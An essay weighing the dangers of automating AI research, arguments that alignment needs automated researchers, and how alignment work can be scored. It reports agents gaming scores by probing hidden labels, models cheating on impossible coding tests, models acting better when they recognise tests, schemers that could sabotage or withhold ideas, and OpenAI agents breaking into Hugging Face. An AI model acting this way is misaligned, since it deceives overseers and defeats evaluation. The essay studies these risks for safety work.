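- **Direct harm:** the damage people or AI systems could do with the resulting ability, even if AI advanced no further.
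- **Separability:** how easily researchers could avoid this work and still build useful systems. Work that is easy to separate is not more dangerous for that reason, but giving it up costs less.
- **Counterfactual effect:** the difference that one more project makes, given what everyone else would do anyway.
- **Defensive value:** how much the same ability helps people protect themselves.

The counterfactual effect is the hardest to judge. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"*, a post about research into the inner workings of models, suggests asking how much effort others will put into exploiting a new technique, and what the results would look like if its inventor did not publish it. The post also distinguishes improving an existing approach from discovering a new one. If ten teams are adjusting the same kind of scaffold, an eleventh brings the next improvement forward by a few weeks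 at most. A new approach that nobody else was close to finding could bring progress forward by years. A field can therefore have a large effect on the pace of progress even when most of its projects have almost none. A commenter on the post adds that promising results also have an indirect effect, because they attract investors whose money pays for more capabilities research.

The ratings below are rough judgments. Anyone who expects a shortage of compute or data to stop the feedback loop early would lower the first rating for automation research.

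| Kind of research | Effect on the rate of progress | Direct harm | Separability from useful work | Counterfactual effect of one more project | Defensive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation research | Potentially the largest | Low | Low for coding, higher for research judgment | Small for another scaffold, large for a new method | Disputed, because it may help alignment research |
| Larger training runs | Large while spending keeps growing | Hard to predict | Low | Large, because few companies can afford one | Mixed |
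| General reasoning and coding | Large | Moderate | Very low | Small, because many teams compete | High |
| Long-horizon agency | Large | High | Low | Small to moderate | Moderate |
| Cyber and biological capabilities | Small | High | Low for cyber, higher for pathogens | Small for cyber, larger for pathogens | High for cyber, lower for biology |
| Robotics | Small at first, larger if chips run short | Moderate | Low | Small | Low |

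A larger training run improves many abilities at once, and developers find out exactly which ones only by testing the model. Each larger run needs more money and chips from outside the research process, so the gains stop when spending stops growing. Automation research could in principle keep speeding up progress with a fixed stock of chips.

Long-horizon agency is the ability to pursue a goal for hours or days without help. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional listed multi-day experiments among the tasks that models still did unreliably, so progress in agency directly improves research agents. It also makes AI systems themselves more dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needed persistence as well as hacking skill. Agency is the only capability in the table rated high for both the rate of progress and direct harm, which makes it a strong candidate for the most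 dangerous kind of capabilities research.

Robotics could matter more if a chip shortage held back the feedback loop, because robots could help build chip factories and data centers. But robots need data from the physical world, which automated researchers inside a data center cannot collect.

Harmful cyber skills are hard to separate from useful ones because attackers and defenders look for the same security holes. Skill in designing dangerous pathogens has fewer legitimate uses, so developers could leave more of it out of their models.

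Automation research has the highest rating only in the speed column, so it comes first overall only if speed matters more than everything else. Forethought holds that it does, because speed makes each of the other dangers harder to manage. However, general reasoning and coding rate nearly as high in that column, and they may be impossible to separate from automation research.

### Research skill and general skill

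Hyperdimensional argues that much of AI research is software engineering. In its imagined laboratory with a technical staff of 1,000, 800 people look for small gains within the current approach and 200 look for new approaches. The essay cites Dario Amodei's estimate that the small gains together let a single laboratory get about four times as much out of the same compute each year. Both groups spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, so a better coding model for customers also automates a large part of the company's own research. A researcher at a leading company similarly told Field and colleagues that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research.

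If this is right, treating automation research as a separate category adds little, because someone who avoided it and worked on general coding ability instead would contribute to the same acceleration.

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this objection. The coding agents that speed up research at Anthropic are also products for ordinary software developers. Published automation research has had more modest results, such as The AI Scientist's workshop paper and the Darwin Gödel Machine's improved scaffolds. The reasoning models that brought an earlier acceleration were also a general advance. So far, work on general reasoning and coding has a stronger claim to being the most dangerous kind of capabilities research than automation research in the narrow sense. That conclusion could change if Anthropic published what it redacted from METR's assessment, since companies may be doing effective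 automation research in private.

The best reply is that good research takes judgment, which coding skill does not provide. Fifteen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. One PhD student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Experts with decades of experience also find it hard to pick out the valuable ideas.

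The two rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues are consistent with this reply. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) cites the study as a reason to doubt that runaway improvement is near. He argues that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers has made models much better at coding and mathematics, but that this doesn't mean they are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. He also expects many copies of one model to converge on the same ideas, which he compares to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

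Salvaggio's doubts about self-improvement strengthen the case for treating some automation research as a special category. If AI systems don't gain research judgment as they get better at coding, someone has to work on judgment directly, for example by training them to predict which experiments will succeed. This would be a recognizable kind of research, and it would target the part of the work that people still do and that limits the overall pace. If judgment improves by itself as models become more capable, almost no research would belong in the special category. Two failed papers are not enough evidence to decide between these possibilities, especially as the agents ran on models that their developers have since surpassed.

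Automation research overlaps with general coding, so much of the danger comes from work that almost nobody wants to give up, because millions of people benefit from it. The overlap doesn't make automation research any safer.

### Broad automation instead of research automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett object in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that research contributes less to economic progress than people in the AI industry assume. Output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Research and development funded by private companies contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research contributed about as much again, which brings the total to only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from additional capital, such as more and better machines. The American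 economy also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so they expect AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that automating AI research alone would speed up AI very much, because compute for experiments would run short. The elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If it were the same between ideas and experiments in AI research, the acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient, but they say there is no good estimate of the true value. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* likewise expects no fast takeoff, though it accepts that AI is improving itself. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by contrast, finds that the feedback is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns even with fixed computing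 power.

Finally, Erdil and Barnett argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that only six require abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They conclude that by the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will already have taken over many routine jobs, and the public will have noticed. But the list is weak evidence about machine-learning research, because experiments in that field run on computers. For machine learning, the argument has to depend on other skills they mention, such as seeing a long project through and working with a team.

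*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI research might be among the first remote jobs to be automated. If the first capable AI workers are expensive to run, companies will use them to replace their most highly paid staff, such as AI researchers. AI companies know this job better than any other and have records of how their own staff do it. Few regulations require a human to do it. Research also tolerates mistakes, because a field can benefit greatly from one brilliant idea among many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to succeed almost every time.

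The response adds that economic value is a poor guide to strategic importance. A country that automated only its research on AI, chips and weapons might grow more slowly than one that automated its shops and offices, and still end up stronger. This is the better answer to Erdil and Barnett, whose figures measure contributions to growth. A technology can add little to national income and still be very dangerous, as nuclear weapons are. In a LessWrong reply to a reader of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of the two says he expects AI to match or exceed people at virtually everything in the long run, so the dispute is not about how capable AI will eventually become.

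Evidence from 2026 weakens part of Erdil and Barnett's case. They pointed out that earlier automation of programming had brought only marginal gains in research, and they expected AI progress to come mainly from more computing infrastructure. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance, not to faster growth in compute. AI therefore seems to have sped up AI research substantially before taking over most ordinary jobs. But this evidence comes from one company, and Erdil and Barnett's prediction about the order of events concerns full automation, which has not happened in AI research or in ordinary jobs.

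### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that even very fast progress inside AI companies would change the world slowly. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they compare AI to electricity and say that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. Several slow steps separate development from deployment: developers have to turn a model into a product, users have to learn to work with it, and organizations and laws have to adapt.

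The last step can take a long time, as it did when factories adopted electricity. Owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, which did not work well. They took about 40 years to rearrange factories around the assembly line and change how they trained and hired workers. Cotra and Narayanan discuss a similar delay in AI in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* A self-driving car has to drive in real traffic to make mistakes it can learn from, and people may be reluctant to be the test subjects.

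Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk from July, Narayanan gives the example of new medical treatments, which often need trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. He expects early self-improving systems to get better at things that are easy to measure, such as speed and efficiency, but much less at creativity.

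The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and answers that the resulting models will be capable enough to make all such limits irrelevant. This assumes much of what is in dispute, because even a very intelligent model would still have to wait for the results of a ten-year trial unless it found a way to do without the trial.

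A better reply is that most of these delays do not apply inside an AI company. The developer of a research agent is also its first user, knows how it works, and can start using it before it becomes a product. The agent's failures happen in the company's own experiments, where they do little damage. AI research can therefore speed up while hospitals and law firms have barely started to adapt, and society's slow adaptation becomes part of the problem. Harm can also come before release, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident makes it difficult to maintain Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier claim that keeping AI under control is possible even without alignment and doesn't seem "particularly hard".

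METR's findings on Anthropic are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's main thesis, which predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Narayanan says the framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes future effects very different from past ones. His team's measurements also support the thesis. Over about two years, AI agents became much more accurate, but their reliability, which includes giving consistent results and recovering from mistakes, rose by only five to ten percentage points. An unreliable agent is a poor replacement for a bank clerk but may be good enough for research, where a company can run the same experiment a hundred times and keep the best result.

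Slow adoption weakens the argument that automation research is the most dangerous kind of capabilities research, but more for some dangers than for others. It gives people time to respond to lost jobs or to new weapons that take factories to build, but much less protection against an agent with access to its developer's own computers.

### Harm without a feedback loop

Cyber and biological capabilities can cause harm even if AI never improves itself, so that harm does not depend on disputed estimates of r or on whether compute runs short. Cyber harm has already happened, as in the break-ins at Hugging Face and OpenAI, whereas the harm from automated AI research is still mostly a forecast. Forethought wants the same controls on large training runs aimed at engineered pathogens as on those aimed at automated AI research, so it evidently does not consider the feedback loop the only thing worth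 restricting.

Those who still consider automation research the most dangerous can answer that models acquire many of these skills through general progress. If that progress speeds up, dangerous skills arrive sooner and reach more people before anyone has prepared. Faster research therefore raises all of these dangers, while a project that teaches a model about pathogens raises only one. This is what the interviewees meant by a meta risk.

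But a large increase in one danger can be worse than a small increase in ten. A model that gave many people the means to start a pandemic would be a catastrophe at any pace of AI research, and automation research would have to speed up progress a great deal to do comparable damage. A tenfold acceleration across the industry would probably be enough, but it is not clear that a doubling at one company would be.

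Faster progress is also more harmful in biology than in cybersecurity, because vaccines take longer to produce than software patches. Work that gives models dangerous biological skills is therefore worst when AI research is already accelerating, because that leaves the least time to build defenses.

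## Does solving alignment require automated researchers?

Some of the people most worried about fast AI progress still want AI systems to take over AI research, because they think alignment depends on it. Their argument has four steps:

1. People working alone will not solve alignment before AI systems much more capable than today's exist.
2. Automated alignment researchers could do the work in time.
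3. These automated researchers need the abilities that automation research builds.
4. Automation research should therefore go ahead, perhaps steered towards the abilities that matter most for alignment.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps only if the automated researchers are also trustworthy enough to use and the companies that own them devote enough of the researchers' labor to alignment. Otherwise, automation research shortens the time available to solve alignment and does little to help solve it.

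### Where the argument comes from

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, made an early version of this argument in March 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Leike's product is an AI system that speeds up alignment research and is aligned well enough to do so safely. He reasoned that a complete solution to alignment might be too hard for people to find, but that they may be able to build a system that helps them find it. The system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work much faster and try many things at once.

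Much depends on Leike's belief that judging an alignment idea is easier than having one. If he is right, a model could produce a million proposals and researchers would only have to recognize a good one. He gave the same reason for optimism on the 80,000 Hours podcast, though how reliably people can check such work is itself a difficult problem.

OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to solve alignment for superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and run it on vast amounts of compute. Other AI systems would help evaluate work that people found hard to judge. The team also wanted to train some models to be misaligned, to check whether its tests would catch them. Trustworthiness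 was part of the goal from the start, according to the summary in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP.

OpenAI disbanded the team before the four years were up. The company now aims to build an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. That description doesn't limit the system to alignment research. Fortune reports that many AI safety experts fear self-improving AI, though some people still hope it will bring a breakthrough in alignment.

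The most detailed defense of the argument is *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher and former adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who is now at Anthropic. He compares two paths to an aligned superintelligence. In the first, people work out how to build it by themselves. In the second, they build AI systems that safely do alignment research at the level of top human experts, then use those systems to help build the superintelligence. He argues that the second path is feasible whenever the first is, because an aligned human-level researcher is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and that it may be feasible even when the first is not.

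Carlsmith's comparison shows which paths could succeed, but it is less helpful on which is safer. A field that would have solved alignment in 30 years without AI help could still fail if it tried to build automated researchers. The attempt could bring superintelligence forward by 20 years and produce researchers that are unreliable.

### Whether people have enough time

Nobody knows how much work alignment will take or how long people have to do it. Carlsmith accepts that the problem could turn out to be easy, or that AI progress could be slow enough for people to manage alone, but he thinks it unwise to count on either. He most fears that AI systems will greatly speed up capabilities research while safety research still depends on people, who are few and work slowly. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic makes this fear more reasonable than it was when he wrote the essay.

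However, automation research also contributes to the shortage of time it is supposed to relieve. Suppose people need 20 years to solve alignment and much stronger systems are 15 years away. Automated researchers then have to save five years. If automation research brings the stronger systems forward to year 8, they have to save 12 years, seven of them because of that research. They might still manage it, but anyone who cites the shortage as a reason for automation research should count only the original five years.

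People could also create more time by pausing the development of more capable systems. A long enough pause would make the first premise false, because human researchers could finish the work at their own speed. Carlsmith considers a sustained global pause one of the main alternatives to automating alignment research. It could also leave time to enhance human researchers, for instance with brain-computer interfaces. But he is pessimistic about achieving a pause that long, so he doesn't want to rely on it.

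Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they may be misaligned, takes a similar position in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). The essay is about handing over safety work to AI in a hurry, but it calls buying more time "highly preferable". Redwood expects the necessary tests to be a "huge mess" if developers have only a few months, and much easier if they have a few years.

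Carlsmith and Redwood therefore accept the first premise mainly as a forecast of what governments and companies will do. Someone who thinks a pause is achievable can reject that premise without claiming that alignment is easy. That view has become somewhat more plausible since Carlsmith wrote his essay, because more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies have asked for tools to pace the automation of AI research. Their request still falls far short of a pause lasting decades.

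A related argument defends capabilities research in general. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*, a 2022 LessWrong post, argues that researchers need to study advanced systems to learn how to align them. It also suggests that capabilities research moves more slowly now than it would later, with more computing power, so doing it early would give alignment researchers more time with realistic systems. Its example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that answered questions it knew nothing about with confident nonsense, which gave researchers a simple form of deception to study.

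A commenter on the post illustrates the choice with made-up numbers. Researchers could have ten years to prepare but see the relevant kind of AI only in the last two, or have six years and see it throughout. Another commenter replies that the argument works only if capabilities research now makes later development more gradual. If it just makes everything happen some number of years earlier, alignment researchers lose that many years of work.

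Automation research does poorly on this test because it aims to speed up later progress. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would allow larger jumps in ability from one model to the next, so society could no longer learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability. In 2022, alignment researchers also had a more pressing need for better models to study than they do now, since today's models already show many of the faults they want to understand.

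### More researchers or more years

Even if automated researchers can do an enormous amount of work, they may not do it soon enough. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this point against researchers who defend their projects as helping alignment more than capabilities. He thinks most such projects do more harm than good, and uses a simplified model to explain why.

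Suppose aligning a highly capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years because every step builds on the one before. People can work on all four pieces at once, but adding more people doesn't shorten any of them.

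If the AI is 26 years away, researchers who start immediately on the long pieces will finish with a year to spare. A project that completed all 900 of the other person-years at once but made the AI arrive two years sooner would guarantee failure, because it would leave only 24 years for work that takes 25. The project would still look very worthwhile if it were judged by the hours of research it completed.

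Soares expects theoretical work to be the most sequential, since researchers have to find the right concepts before they can build on them. He reads the history of mathematics and physics as showing that fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts, and that it takes a new generation to replace them. Observing how current systems behave is much easier to divide among many people. His numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much of alignment research is sequential. If most of it is experiments that can run in parallel, his objection is much weaker.

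The model also assumes that researchers think at human speed. Redwood imagines a project in which each AI system works at perhaps 50 times that speed, so 25 years of thinking would take six months. Fast AI labor could therefore remove most of the serial limit if the long pieces consist almost entirely of thinking.

Automated researchers may not speed up every step, because some steps have to wait for a training run to finish and others for people to understand and check a result. If a tenth of each 25-year piece stays at human speed, that part takes 2.5 years and the rest takes a little over five months. The total is almost three years, still far less than 25. It is less certain that AI systems would replace mistaken concepts the way a new generation of scientists does. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents held on to weak approaches instead of starting again.

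Automated researchers would speed up capabilities research too. Suppose the first ones good enough for the long pieces arrive when superintelligence is three years away at the current pace. If companies use them to make capabilities progress ten times as fast, the three years shrink to 3.6 months. In that time, researchers running at 50 times human speed could do 15 years of thinking, ten years less than needed. Delaying superintelligence by another two and a half months would make up the difference.

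In this example, time is still the scarce resource, as Soares says, but a month is worth far more once fast automated researchers exist. The best plan would then be to reach that point and pause there for a while. Soares considers this plan in an imagined dialogue with a capabilities researcher who promises to pause. He doubts that much time would be left by then, because several groups would probably make the same discoveries at about the same time, others could steal them, and excited developers would convince themselves that it was safe to continue. If he is right, the argument fails even if automated researchers think faster, because nobody would pause for the extra two and a half months.

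### Whether alignment needs automation research

The third premise is largely true as a claim about abilities. Much of alignment research consists of experiments on AI models, which require the same coding, debugging and interpretation of results as other machine-learning research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) sets out a plan that begins with agents writing code, running experiments and designing tests of other models. An agent that could do all these tasks for alignment research could also do most of them for capabilities research.

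Even if solving alignment requires automated researchers, people who care about alignment don't necessarily have to build them. Leike saw in 2022 that a system very similar to his minimal viable product might speed up AI progress more than alignment. He argued that companies would probably automate machine-learning research anyway, as soon as their models were good enough, so his project would not change the overall pace. But if these abilities are coming anyway, alignment researchers can wait for them and concentrate on using them well. The coding agents that speed up research at Anthropic support this view, since they are also ordinary products.

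Carlsmith says that using AI for safety doesn't require anyone to make AI labor available sooner, since researchers can prepare to use a lot of it once it exists. He still favors speeding up some applications that are especially useful for safety, particularly those that overlap little with general capabilities. He also doubts that safety researchers should hold back much to avoid advancing capabilities. Companies already spend so much on capabilities that a safety project adds comparatively little, and even a modest safety benefit could outweigh that addition. This argument depends on how replaceable the project's contribution to capabilities is.

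Critics see a tension in such defenses. People who want to improve an AI system's judgment for the sake of alignment tend to say that companies have neglected the problem and that a small team could make quick progress. When asked about side effects, they sometimes say that companies have already made all the easy gains, so a small team could hardly matter. Both claims can be true only if the ability is valuable for alignment but not very useful for capabilities research.

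### Which abilities should come first

The ability to fully automate safety work might qualify. Redwood wants AI systems to gain this ability earlier relative to when they gain more dangerous ones.

Suppose that, if nobody intervenes, AI systems will be able to automate safety work in nine years and will reach the more dangerous abilities in ten. Different projects would change the gap as follows:

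| Project | Safety work automated | More dangerous abilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 9 years | 10 years | 12 months |
| Helps safety work much more than capabilities | 8 years | 9¾ years | 21 months |
| Helps both equally | 8 years | 9 years | 12 months |
| Builds an ability that companies would have in time anyway | 9 years | 10 years | 12 months |

In the second row, safety work gains nine months. In the third row, the gap stays the same, but everyone whose work depends on calendar time loses a year, including people negotiating a pause or developing ways to verify how companies use their chips. The last project makes a negligible difference.

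Redwood gives several reasons to want a longer gap. Automated researchers would have more time to prepare for later dangers. Developers could also hand safety work to weaker systems, which are less likely to be scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Without a longer gap, there is also a small chance that AI systems would become able to take over before they could fully automate safety work.

Companies have strong commercial reasons to improve AI at research with quick, checkable results, so Redwood expects them to do this without help. It expects them to pay less attention to judgment on conceptual questions, strategy, and what it calls wisdom. It thinks making AI more useful in general is a poor choice in most circumstances, because that would speed up AI progress as a whole. By this standard, most published automation research belongs in the third or fourth row of the table, because it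 improves coding and automatically scored experiments, which companies want anyway.

Better conceptual judgment might belong in the second row, but only if companies use it well. A careful company could hand over safety work to a smaller model and spend the time it saved on testing. A company that kept training until a fixed date would end up with a model just as large as it would have had otherwise, but better at strategy, including strategies for deceiving its developers. The improvement also helps less if people insist on checking every step, because the automated researchers still have to wait for them.

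Critics doubt that anyone can improve this kind of judgment without improving capabilities research too. Current AI systems reason poorly about questions with no checkable answer, which holds back both alignment and capabilities research. Techniques also spread beyond their original purpose. Asking a model to think step by step, which seemed a harmless way to get better answers, helped inspire the reasoning models that later sped up AI progress. Even training a model to reason well about philosophy, which looks more specific to alignment, might improve its reasoning about messy questions of all kinds.

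Critics also object that ability may not be what delays automated alignment research. If a laboratory cannot tell whether a capable system is honest, building that system a year earlier doesn't let the laboratory use it a year earlier. Direct work on alignment, such as making models less likely to recognize that they are being tested, would then speed up the arrival of automated alignment research at least as much, with fewer side effects. This is a strong objection to speeding up conceptual ability now, because the benefit depends on a difference between the two kinds of research that nobody has measured. The objection would be weaker if researchers found a training method that improved philosophical reasoning without changing the rest of a model's research ability.

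### Trusting automated alignment researchers

Using AI to solve alignment is circular, because somebody first has to align the AI that does the work. Leike and Carlsmith answer that aligning this AI is much easier than aligning a superintelligence, because it only needs to match top human experts and people can keep supervising it. Some of the work may not require an AI with long-term goals or much understanding of its own situation, and Carlsmith thinks one without these is less likely to scheme.

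Carlsmith describes three ways to get trustworthy work from automated researchers. The first capable systems might not be schemers, which he finds plausible if they arrive soon and resemble current models. If they would scheme by default, developers might detect and prevent the scheming. If that fails, developers could still try to get useful research from systems that may be working against them, by checking every result strictly and limiting the systems' opportunities to do harm. He finds this last option frightening and says developers should first look for a different plan.

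Checking for sabotage is harder than checking for mistakes. A manager reviewing code may catch the bugs an employee overlooked but miss the ones the employee hid on purpose. A scheming system could also hold back its best ideas, which would be difficult to notice because nobody knows what those ideas are. Even a system with no hidden aims could flatter its reviewers or cheat on its tests. Such faults usually waste time and money in capabilities research, but in alignment research a faulty safety argument could lead a company to release a dangerous system, and the company might not be able to correct the mistake afterward.

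If the first AI systems to take over the work from humans are sufficiently aligned and competent, Redwood's essay tentatively estimates a greater than 90% chance that they would manage the remaining risks, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. At 50 times human speed, a month is equivalent to about four years of thinking, and the systems could also try to buy more time. But the essay says a rushed handover would carry huge risks, and most of it sets aside the possibility that the systems are scheming.

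### Spending their labor on alignment

A company with trustworthy automated researchers could still assign nearly all of them to capabilities, and each competitor has a commercial reason to do so. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside companies, or society's ability to respond. Carlsmith considers a lack of time, compute, staff or effort an extremely serious way for the plan to fail. He wants companies to hold back on capabilities even if they have automated alignment researchers, because he thinks doing the alignment work frantically in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be very dangerous.

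Redwood thinks the extra effort needed to keep AI systems safe and competent enough to trust could be anywhere from a negligible fraction of the effort that goes into making them more capable to ten times that effort. As an example of what companies have been willing to promise, OpenAI's Superalignment plan pledged 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. A company that continually gave 20% of its research compute to alignment and 80% to capabilities would use a quarter as much for alignment as for capabilities. That would be plenty at the low end of Redwood's range and far too little at the high end. OpenAI's pledge was smaller than this because it didn't cover chips the company acquired later.

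A company that justifies automation research by saying alignment needs it could publish what share of its automated labor goes to alignment. Companies do not yet systematically report even how much automated labor they use, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them uses it as that justification requires.

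## Can alignment research be automated as well as capabilities research?

AI agents have already outperformed people on some alignment problems. Anthropic published the two main studies in 2026, and in both, a computer could score every attempt. Many central questions in alignment have no automatic score, so agents may speed up alignment research much less than capabilities research even if companies use them equally for both.

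### Why capabilities research is easier to score

Lermen argues that capabilities research is easier to automate because it has clear measures of success. When the coding test SWE-bench Verified came out in 2024, the best published model solved about 20% of its problems, and by early 2026 several models solved more than 85%. An agent that tries a new training method can run such a test and learn whether the method helped. Researchers have few comparable tests for honesty or corrigibility (accepting correction from people). They also haven't settled how a system should behave when the people it answers to give it conflicting instructions.

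Lermen adds that a model cannot fake high performance. A model that can't prove a theorem won't pass a proof checker by trying to look good, whereas a model with a hidden aim can answer honestly for the length of a test. The difference is real, but ability scores aren't fully reliable either. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by four researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, though people tend to discover that kind of cheating when they use the code.

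The Institute's researchers distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research. Alignment researchers ultimately want to know whether a powerful system would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely find out by giving it that chance. Instead they measure something related, such as its answers to an honesty test, and have to judge how much the result means.

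Suppose agents do work that can be scored ten times as fast as people and don't help with the rest. If 90% of capabilities research can be scored but only 40% of alignment research, capabilities research becomes 5.3 times as fast and alignment research only 1.6 times. These shares are invented, and the real gap could be smaller. Parts of capabilities research are also hard to score, such as choosing which question to study, and Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up safety research as well. Still, alignment research probably won't speed up more than capabilities research.

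### Models that recognize tests

A model that can recognize tests can behave better in them than it usually does. Suppose a model lies in 10% of ordinary conversations but recognizes 80% of tests and never lies in those. Its measured rate of lying is 2%. An agent searching for training methods that lower this number might find one that makes the model more honest, or one that helps the model recognize 95% of tests. The second method would cut the measured rate to 0.5% without changing how often the model lies in ordinary conversations. If the agent is given only the score, it has no reason to prefer the first method.

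Lermen collects several findings on how well models recognize tests. In one study, a version of Claude spontaneously mentioned in up to 33% of cases that it was being evaluated. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given one transcript from a test and one from real use, and told them apart about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Mythos Preview often recognized tests without saying so. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal behind this recognition, the model misbehaved modestly more often, for example by going along with harmful instructions. Its normal test scores therefore probably overstated its good behavior a little.

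Realistic tests can reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The models did little better than chance at telling these runs from real use, and none of them sabotaged the research. But those models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, so tests that were realistic enough for older models may not be realistic enough for newer ones.

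Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, has said that models are becoming more aligned with every iteration, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* He may be right, but models that got better at recognizing when they are being tested would produce some of the same evidence.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

The earlier of Anthropic's two studies avoided this difficulty by choosing a problem with known answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked how a weak model can best train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

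The teacher was a language model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the student had four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The student learned from the teacher's judgments, many of them wrong, and the researchers then checked the student against the correct labels. They scored each method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

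PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy when trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% with correct labels but reaches only 65% with the teacher's, the PGR is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. A score of 1 means that the student does as well with the teacher's labels as it would with correct ones.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. The agents worked 800 hours in total, roughly seven times what two people work in seven eight-hour days, and they could invent their own methods, while the people were adjusting known ones. The agents' result is still impressive because their work cost only about $18,000, or $22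 an hour.

People still helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Requiring a fixed sequence of steps also hurt their results, because it pushed them into full experiments before they had done a quick check of whether an idea made sense.

The agents gamed the score in ways that Wen and colleagues had not foreseen. On a mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding task, an agent ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also worked out hidden labels by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed and seeing which version scored higher. Others retrained a model with many random starting values and kept whichever version happened to score highest. Limiting the number of submissions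 stopped these tricks only when the limit was extremely tight.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the team detected and disqualified such entries. But the agents could still check their scores as often as they liked, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. Applying the finished methods to new tasks, with only their settings adjusted, gives better evidence. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other method the team tried scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results on code worse.

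Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no significant improvement. Its summary says this was the agents' most effective method, but the technical post describes a different one, which had scored 0.78 on the original task. The best method may therefore never have been tested at full scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that the lack of improvement was due to their simple way of reading the large model's preferences, though they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were developed on.

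### Ten known failures

The later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covers ten problems closer to what a company has to fix before releasing a model. They include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), leaks of personal information, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching for a training method that would reduce it in a small open model. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip.

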